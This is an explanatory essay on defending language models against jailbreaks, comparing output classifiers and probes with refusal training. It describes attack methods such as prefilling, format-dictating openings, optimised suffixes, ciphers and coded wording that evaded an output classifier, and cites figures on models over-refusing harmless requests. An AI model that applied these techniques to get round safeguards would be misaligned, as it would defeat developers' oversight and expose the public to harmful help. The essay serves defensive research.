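# Detecting jailbreaks in a model's output compared with training the model to refuse

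## What are the two defences, and at what point does each act?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They learned from so much human writing that they can explain most of chemistry, biology and computing, including the dangerous parts. A developer would like the model to help a chemistry student and refuse someone planning a poisoning, but both type into the same box, and either can lie about who they are.

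Developers have two main defences. Refusal training is any training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that it declines harmful requests. Output detection checks what the model has written, during or after generation, and blocks or reports the answer if it looks harmful, without changing the weights.

The large developers use both defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of abusers as the layers of the company's approach. Anthropic has a similar list and adds controls on who gets access. So the practical disagreement is about how much protection each defence provides and which one engineers should work on next.

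### One request, from prompt to answer

When someone asks a chatbot how to purify a legally restricted chemical, an input classifier may check the prompt before the chatbot's model sees it. A classifier here is a separate AI model, usually a smaller one, that only scores text for harmfulness. Anthropic's researchers train theirs from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. If the score is too high, the system blocks the request before the chatbot's model starts writing.

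If the prompt passes, the guarded model (the one whose answers the classifiers check) begins to write, and refusal training takes effect. The model generates likely text without having to look up a rule, and its training, completed before the user sent the prompt, has made a polite refusal the most likely text after a request like this one. The same process can produce either a refusal or a recipe, and a jailbreak words or disguises the request so that the recipe becomes more likely again.

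If the model answers, a detector may check the answer before the user sees it. An output classifier checks only the answer, while an exchange classifier checks it together with the prompt, which matters because an answer can look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past an output classifier by having the model use substitute words that made sense only alongside the prompt. A third kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

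A system can respond to a classifier's flag without refusing outright. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests and notified users of the switch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September 2026 model has classifiers that read its activations and can pause its output while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If the content is harmless, the output resumes. OpenAI applies this pause only to higher-risk uses, but a two-stage monitor covers all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges them.

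For biology, OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. This is the main argument for having two defences, since the second would add nothing if every prompt that got past the model's refusals also got past the classifier.

### When to check an answer

Output detection can happen at three different times, and the choice decides whether it can prevent harm or only respond to it.

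The earliest point at which an output check can act is during generation. Chatbots normally stream, so the user sees each word as the model writes it, and the check has to keep pace. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a set limit, the system cuts the stream. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier works on small batches of tokens instead. Either can stop a dangerous answer before its useful part, but neither can take back text the user has already seen. A fault in the set-up of Anthropic's testing showed how much this matters. It let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one of the resulting reports looked like a complete defeat of the system, even though the classifier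 had worked.

A developer can instead hold back the whole answer until it has been checked. OpenAI does this with pictures in ChatGPT Images 2.0, where a monitor examines the final image before the user sees it. This lets the check use the full answer and stops any of it from leaking before the check finishes, but the user has to wait. Users already wait for a picture, but someone who asked for three pages of text would see nothing until the last sentence was done. Sharma and colleagues treated streaming and a quick first word as requirements for any defence that a company could deploy.

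The last opportunity to detect a jailbreak comes after delivery, when the developer reviews logs. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain risk levels to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review, which can lead to stricter blocking, loss of access to some capabilities, suspension or a ban. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests that would look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, also suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

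Refusal training, the input classifier and the two earlier output checks can all stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. Log review happens after the answer has arrived, so it cannot take back an answer that somebody has already copied. It can still prevent some later harm, because a ban after the third harmful answer stops that account from getting a fourth, and the developer can use the logs to find what the other layers missed. How much this helps depends on how many answers an attacker needs.

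### How to score a defence

Four terms recur in comparisons of these systems. To help distinguish them, the example below gives invented counts for 1,000 exchanges with a chatbot that has both refusal training and an output classifier.

| | Model refuses | Classifier blocks | Answer reaches user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 30 | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges | 10 | 19 | 921 | 950 |
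| All exchanges | 40 | 35 | 925 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, here 4 of 50, or 8%. Without the classifier, it would have been 20 of 50, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier blocks, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it blocks, here 35 of 1,000, or 3.5%. The false positive rate and the flag rate exclude the model's own 10 mistaken refusals, which are just as annoying to users as the classifier's mistaken blocks.

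In this example the classifier catches 16 of the 20 harmful answers that get written and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless exchanges. Yet more than half of its blocks fall on harmless exchanges, because there are so many more of them. The example also assumes a high rate of jailbreak attempts, one in every twenty exchanges. If the rate were one in a thousand, the same classifier would block about 20 harmless exchanges in every thousand and stop a jailbreak roughly once in every three thousand exchanges. A usable classifier needs an error rate far below 2%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's real traffic and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. Companies tend to quote the flag rate for live traffic, I suspect because they can calculate it directly from the logs, whereas to calculate a false positive rate someone has to decide which blocks were mistakes.

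The fourth term is the threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange or passes it on for a closer look. Somebody has to choose this score. In the invented example, a lower threshold might let through 1 harmful answer instead of 4 but block 60 harmless exchanges instead of 19. The attack success rate would fall to 2% and the false positive rate would rise above 6%, with no change to the classifier. In their first experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the system resisted attack.

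Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards as a whole triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

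An attack success rate needs more care than the other figures because it depends partly on how the test is run. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies with experiments of its own, shows that the rate varies with the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of questions and the judge of what counts as harmful. A low rate can even mean that the model failed to understand a disguised request, rather than that it resisted it. The rate also depends on which layers were running. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the bare GPT-6 Astra model leave out the production classifiers, so they measure refusal training and are a poor guide to what an attacker would face in the finished product.

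### Why universal jailbreaks worry developers most

An attack success rate counts every harmful answer equally, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing the leading companies' models, Xander Davies contrasts a chatbot that says something toxic once with a method for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of it.

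An expert in chemical weapons has little use for a chatbot's advice on them. A non-expert might gain a lot, but according to Sharma and colleagues, only if the answers are reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. The answers also have to cover nearly all the questions that come up along the way, and be far more detailed and specific than an encyclopedia.

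Suppose a project needs ten answers, and a jailbreak works on each question half the time, independently. The chance of getting all ten on the first try is about one in a thousand. If the jailbreak works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. A real attacker can retry, but each retry gives a classifier another chance to flag the attempt and adds another entry to the log. OpenAI gives a similar reason for worrying less about a single biological or chemical answer that gets past one layer. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

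This affects what counts as a successful attack in tests. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their prototype, they set ten forbidden questions and looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. By that standard, someone who gets detailed answers to only two has found a flaw but has not broken the system.

The argument is weaker for computer security, where one answer can be enough. A single unknown flaw in widely used software is valuable, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for an output that reveals one, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Narrow jailbreaks can also have large consequences for the developer. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic judged the jailbreak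 minor because several weaker models could do the same. But after the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks.

No developer has ruled out universal jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past every system it tested, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

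### What would make one defence more practical

Coverage, meaning how many jailbreaks a defence stops and of what kind, is therefore only part of the comparison between refusal training and output detection. A company will not keep a defence that turns away too many legitimate users, and it may never deploy one that adds heavily to its computing costs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so the speed and side effects of the fix matter a good deal too. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

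Which defence is more practical depends on coverage, wrongly refused requests, running cost and ease of repair. Coverage also raises the question of what a detector should look for. Some jailbreaks contain a format instruction, a part of the prompt that dictates the answer's structure or opening words. If such formats were distinctive enough, a simple filter could recognise the jailbreak by the answer's format, without judging whether the chemistry in the answer is dangerous.

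## How is a model trained to refuse, and why do jailbreaks still work?

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests and to answer in whatever format the user asks for. An instruction about format can make these two goals conflict. The usual refusal training is weak against such instructions because it mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

### Learning from examples, comparisons and attacks

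After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model refuses very little. This stage only teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at this stage, Llama-2-7B complied with 69% of 330 harmful instructions and Gemma-7B with 85%.

The simplest remedy is supervised training on examples. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and continues training the model on the pairs. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing the target text. For a request q and a refusal r made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, give the standard loss as

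loss = −log P(r | q) = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

P(r | q) is the probability that the model writes the whole refusal after the request. The sum has one term for each token in the refusal, and a term is large if the model gave that token a low probability. Each training step changes the weights slightly to make these tokens more likely.

Preference training adds comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to write strange text that happens to score well.

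Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Each comparison has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For a harmful request, y⁺ is the refusal and y⁻ the harmful answer. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, than in the frozen copy. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the term in square brackets equals log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

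The probabilities in this formula are for complete answers, so training can lower the loss by making any part of the harmful answer unlikely, even just its first word.

In adversarial training, testers attack the model, and the developer pairs the prompts that worked with refusals and trains the model on them, often for several rounds. This can work very well against those attacks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. It resisted every role-play jailbreak they tried, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks of many kinds worked. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it had probably learned to refuse the format as well as the harmful content.

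### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One, which they call competing objectives, is that the model's safety training favours one continuation while its training to predict text and follow instructions favours another.

Format instructions show clearly how a jailbreak can work. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful and also tells the model to open its answer cheerfully and agreeably. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and developers penalise models for declining harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. It then has to continue a text that has already agreed to help. People who agree enthusiastically to explain something rarely refuse in the next sentence, so what the model learned in pretraining makes a refusal very unlikely at this point. If the required structure or style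 excludes the usual words of a refusal, those words also become less likely, and the model becomes more likely to start answering instead.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the dictated opening. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests (22%) when the opening made a refusal unlikely, and to 2 (6%) when it was only a neutral greeting. This supports the explanation, though the sample is small. Claude v1.3 refused every request under both openings, so dictating the opening was a fairly weak jailbreak by itself, even in 2023. Combinations of several techniques were far stronger, and the best succeeded on more than 80% of requests to either model.

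Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, including rare languages, ciphers and file formats. A model may therefore be able to follow a request in an unusual form that looks nothing like the requests it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in a common text encoding, a weakness that the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked because it could rarely understand the encoding.

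Their list of gaps also includes unusual output formats. A format instruction can therefore exploit both weaknesses at once, by competing with the refusal and moving the exchange into a kind of text where the model has seen few refusals.

A model can also refuse a request in one ordinary English wording and answer it in another. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 in two ways for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 refused the version that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

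Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. Training a larger model still means balancing safety against other objectives, and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to classifiers too, since a filter that cannot decode a cipher cannot flag a harmful recipe written in it. However, their evidence for the two causes comes from observing how GPT-4 and Claude behaved, because they had no access to how the companies trained them.

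### Why the first few words matter so much

Refusals nearly always come at the start of an answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues found that in 99.5% of refusals by two Llama 3 models, the refusal wording appeared within the first five tokens. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training has most of its effect on these first few tokens.

Researchers took models that had been pretrained but had no safety training, and forced them to start each answer with a few words of refusal. When the answer opened with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma-7B. The models had learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal, just as an enthusiastic opening leads to an answer.

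Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained versions with the originals on a set of harmful answers. At each token position they measured the KL divergence, which is larger the more two models' predictions for the next token differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of it much as the original did.

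Researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained model continue, a technique called prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer without prefilling, but did so 42% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57% after forty. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this, and some companies have offered prefilling to customers to control the format of answers. A format instruction in the prompt can be used for the same purpose, by asking the model to write the harmful answer's opening itself.

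The training objective helps to explain why safety training is so shallow. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃ … | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor is 1. The model is then safe by that measure, but it would still complete the answer for anyone who got it past the first token. The training data does little to correct this, because the example refusals people write don't begin with part of a harmful answer. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model itself writes, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, few harmful continuations remain to penalise.

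Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six small updates to the weights. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its answers.

### Training a model to stop midway

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse at once, as usual. The other half, they put between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. The resulting text reads oddly because it breaks off mid-step to apologise. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests, with its own earlier answers as targets.

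| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds and adds to the request, and changed sampling settings make the model pick less likely words. The model's usefulness hardly changed. Its answers beat an older reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. Prefilling attacks predictably succeeded much less often, since the new examples look just like prefilled answers. The optimised suffixes are a better test of whether the repair generalises, and on one of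 the two test sets they still worked half as often as before.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues went further with DeRTa, a method that also places part of a harmful answer before a refusal, but adds a second term to the loss that trains the model to produce the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. A single example with an answer hundreds of tokens long therefore trains the switch to a refusal hundreds of times. Across six attacks, the average success rate against Llama 3 70B fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, with almost no loss in helpfulness. For a Mistral model, they report a fall from 79.1% to 8.7%, but that average leaves out one of the six attacks. The average across all six fell from 77.1% to 12.6%.

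The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On the Mistral model, four of the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time after the training, while one that rewords the request and one that presents it as a programming task still succeeded about a third of the time. The training teaches a model to stop when its answer starts to look harmful, so it helps little when the answer looks like ordinary code.

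Researchers have since tried to deepen safety training without relying on spliced examples alone. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and reports that the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. The staged models also resisted prefilling better.

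*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-written answer and reads the model's activations at that point, without changing the weights. These activations show clearly whether the answer is harmful, much more so than those at the answer's last word, and the signal gets stronger as the harmful answer gets longer. A refusal-trained model can evidently carry a readable sign of harm in its activations while it goes on writing the harmful text. Using that sign to stop the answer is close to what a probe does, so there is little difference here between training and detection.

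### Policies, partial answers and internal activations

Other methods change what the model learns to do, rather than how far into the answer the refusal reaches. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI argues that earlier models had to respond instantly and work out the safety rules from thousands of labelled examples, without seeing the rules themselves.

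The new training starts with a reasoning model that has learned only to be helpful. Engineers give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy and record its reasoning and answers, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor examples. The engineers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to answers in line with the policy.

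In OpenAI's published example, a user sent o1 a request in a simple cipher, with instructions meant to keep the decoded text out of the answer. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, described it as an attempt to get around the policy, and went through the relevant rules before refusing. Wei and colleagues had used this kind of disguise to show mismatched generalisation, but here the model's wider abilities helped it refuse. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

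The method seems to transfer less well to small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning from larger models to train six small ones, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and the activations behind those answers stayed close to those of the model before training. Many of the failures were inconsistent, and often more than half of eight attempts at the same prompt were safe. Choosing the attempt whose activations had moved furthest from those of the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks. It also lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and the model has to write eight answers to deliver one.

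For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the goal of the training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues call the new approach safe-completions. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

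reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a complete and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the general explanation. The safety reward model reads the prompt and the final answer together, as an exchange classifier does, but it runs during training rather than while a user waits.

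OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models to compare safe-completion training with the older choice between complying and refusing. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. The remaining mistakes also tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 15% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were of moderate or high severity, compared with 43% for o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. Most of the test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the results are better evidence about ambiguous requests than about determined jailbreaks.

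Circuit breakers act on the model's internal activations. The method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses two collections of text, one harmful and one that the model should still handle normally. Training moves the activations for the harmful text away from their original values and preserves those for the other text. If the model then starts a harmful answer, it loses the activations it needs to continue, however the answer began. The activations often grow sharply when this happens, so a probe can detect it, stop the answer and show the user a message. Here too there was a tradeoff between robustness and usefulness, since taking refusals out of the collection to be preserved made the model more robust but less capable.

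Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, jailbroke circuit-breaker models every time by altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This attack requires access to the model's weights, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not apply to attackers who can only type prompts. The result still suggests that the original robustness figures were too optimistic.

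### The case for training

The most obvious advantage of training a model to refuse is that it needs no second model at run time. The developer does the training once, and the refusal then comes from the same computation that would have produced the answer. No detector has to keep up with the output as it streams or hold back text, and the user does not see a partial answer disappear. Reasoning models lose part of this advantage because their chain of thought takes extra time and computation.

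Refusal training also remains in a model's weights when a company publishes them for download. The company's classifiers stay on its own servers, and the people who run the model can leave out any other filter, so whatever protection remains has to be in the weights. The six updates that undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's training show that this protection may be weak against someone who tries to remove it. Qi and colleagues found that a special loss, which holds the first few tokens near their original probabilities, kept harmful answers at 5% after training on the harmful examples, compared with 89% under the normal loss. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose such a loss on its customers, but someone with a downloaded copy can ignore it.

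A classifier can stop an answer, but a model given safe-completion training can write a better one that explains the general principle, omits the quantities, and tells a legitimate user where to find the rest. This ability matters most in biology and computer security, where students, professionals and attackers ask many of the same questions.

Finally, the model has the most complete information about an exchange. It has the whole conversation, can interpret every language and cipher it could answer in, and, if it reasons first, can infer the purpose of a strange prompt before answering. This is the strongest part of the case if it holds for most models, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

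### Reasoning helps some models much more than others

Turning an ordinary chatbot model into a reasoning model can make it less safe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the versions they came from. On a set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 80% for models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. After supervised training on reasoning, some models also declined to answer 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from less than 1%. Developers usually do this training to improve mathematics and coding, and it can disturb earlier safety training if nothing in the new data preserves it.

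Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 52.0% with thinking and 75.6% without it. For another small model, Pangu-Embedded-7B, the scores were 75.0% and 99.8%. The paper suggests that each reasoning step gives a prompt another chance to steer the model towards a harmful answer. This is plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

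The most detailed study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), tested four open-weight models on harmful and harmless prompts, with thinking on and off. In 70% to 97% of cases, thinking made no difference to whether the model usually refused. In the remaining cases, thinking mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, while it made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. Thinking did not make any of the four better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

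Ri and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before any visible reasoning. It predicted whether the model would end up refusing with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations almost always led to the same outcome. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but most switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

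This does not contradict OpenAI's results with o1, because Ri and colleagues tested only open-weight models of moderate size and leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. The training probably matters too, since OpenAI taught o1 to apply a written policy in its chain of thought, whereas many open models learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code. But when Ri and colleagues applied six methods of safety training on reasoning to the four models, most of the gains against harmful prompts came with more refusals of harmless ones, and four of the methods made GPT-OSS-20B considerably more willing to answer harmful prompts.

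## Is it easier to check an answer than to train a model never to give it?

A safety-trained model can give a harmful answer for either of two reasons. The developer may have defined harm badly, so that the training never covered this kind of answer, or the definition may have been fine and the training too weak to make the model follow it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated the two by training models never to write the word "purple", a rule too simple to define badly. The models still broke it under attack. Searching the output for the word would have caught every violation, but nobody has an equally exact test for harmful answers.

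### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

Kim and colleagues write L(x) for the answer that a system L gives to a prompt x, and D* for the set of all unsafe answers. Nobody can write out D* in full, so the developer works with an approximation, D̂, which might be a written policy, a collection of labelled examples or a classifier trained on them. Choosing D̂ is the definition stage. In the enforcement stage, the developer tries to keep the system's answers out of D̂ by training the model, screening prompts or checking outputs.

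An answer that belongs to D* but not to D̂ gets through even if the enforcement works perfectly. An answer that belongs to D̂ and reaches the user anyway is a failure of enforcement. The measure of success is

defence success rate = P( L(x) ∉ D* ), for prompts x drawn from an attack A

which is 100% minus the attack success rate. Since a defence has to hold against every attack, its result against any single one is only an upper limit on its strength.

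Refusal training can fail at both stages. Its labels are only as good as D̂, and the model may not apply what it learned to prompts unlike those in training. A filter that rejects every answer in D̂ can fail only at the first stage, when D̂ itself is wrong. Kim and colleagues simplify by treating an answer as safe or unsafe regardless of the prompt. This leaves out the coded answers that got past Anthropic's output classifier, which were harmful only when read with the prompt.

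### The Purple Problem

In the test, an output is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". This makes D̂ and D* the same set, so every failure comes from enforcement.

The researchers used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions on 17 topics whose answers might well mention the word "purple", and set aside 285 of them for the final test. The three starting models, with 7 billion weights each, avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained each model by DPO on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without. The attacker in this test knows everything about the system, including the weights.

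After DPO, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. The researchers then ran a search program to find suffixes that would bring the word back, and these worked almost every time. To defend against them, the researchers tried adversarial training, adding ten such suffixes at random to half the training prompts. This gave complete protection against ten new suffixes from the same source, but the protection was no longer complete when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models.

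| Model | Untrained, ordinary questions | DPO, ordinary questions | DPO, optimised suffixes | Adversarial training, earlier kind of suffix | Adversarial training, adapted suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 11.6% | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 10.9% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 15.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

The figures are defence success rates. "Untrained" here means without training on the purple rule.

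A faulty reward model can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues also trained the models by ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect reward, which gave 5 points for an answer without the word and 0 for an answer with it. Under attack, those models avoided the word less than 2% of the time. Screening or altering the prompts didn't help either. The researchers tried rewording each prompt, adding examples of refusals, and rejecting text that looked statistically odd, but once they designed attacks around each defence, the defences' success rates fell to between 0% and 37.5%.

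Training did make the attacks harder to find. For Llama-IT, the search needed 100 steps before any training on the rule, more than 500 after DPO and 2,300 after adversarial training. The extra steps are no great obstacle to someone with a copy of the weights and a few processors, but they could matter more to someone attacking a hosted chatbot, who has to send prompts that the company can count.

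A filter for the same rule takes one line of code. It checks the finished text for the word and replaces the answer if the word is there. Training has to work for every prompt anyone could write, and the search program only has to find one where it fails. The filter works whatever the prompt, because it only checks whether the output contains the word.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a more practical setting, where an attacker tries to make a model reveal secrets it holds. The developer again knew exactly which strings to look for. A filter that compared each response with the list of secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed.

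It is less clear how far the Purple Problem's results apply to real refusal training. The models were small, and "purple" is an arbitrary word that comes up in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as grapes and kings. Harmful answers have more in common with each other, so a general habit of refusing them may be easier to learn. On the other hand, a ban on one word should be among the easiest rules to learn. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will, but only weak evidence of how often a large company's training will fail.

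### From one word to a harmful answer

When asked what colour red and blue make, one of the DPO-trained models replied that they make a colour "intermediate between the two". This answer is safe under the test's rule, but if the aim had been to keep the colour secret, it would be a leak, and the one-line filter would let it through. A chemical procedure can be reworded in far more ways than the name of a colour, so a list of forbidden strings would miss most versions.

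Developers therefore use trained classifiers as filters. In Kim and colleagues' terms, D̂ is then the set of answers that score above the threshold. Enforcement is still exact, almost by construction, because the system blocks everything in that set. Every mistake the classifier makes, including any that an attacker deliberately causes, counts as a flaw in the definition. The classifier is also a neural network, and the Purple Problem gives no reason to think it is harder to fool than the model it guards.

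An output filter makes the attacker's task harder in one respect. A prompt beats refusal training by making the model answer, but if there is also an output filter, the answer must get a low score from it and still be useful to the attacker. Adding a meaningless suffix to the prompt doesn't change the filter's score unless it also changes the answer.

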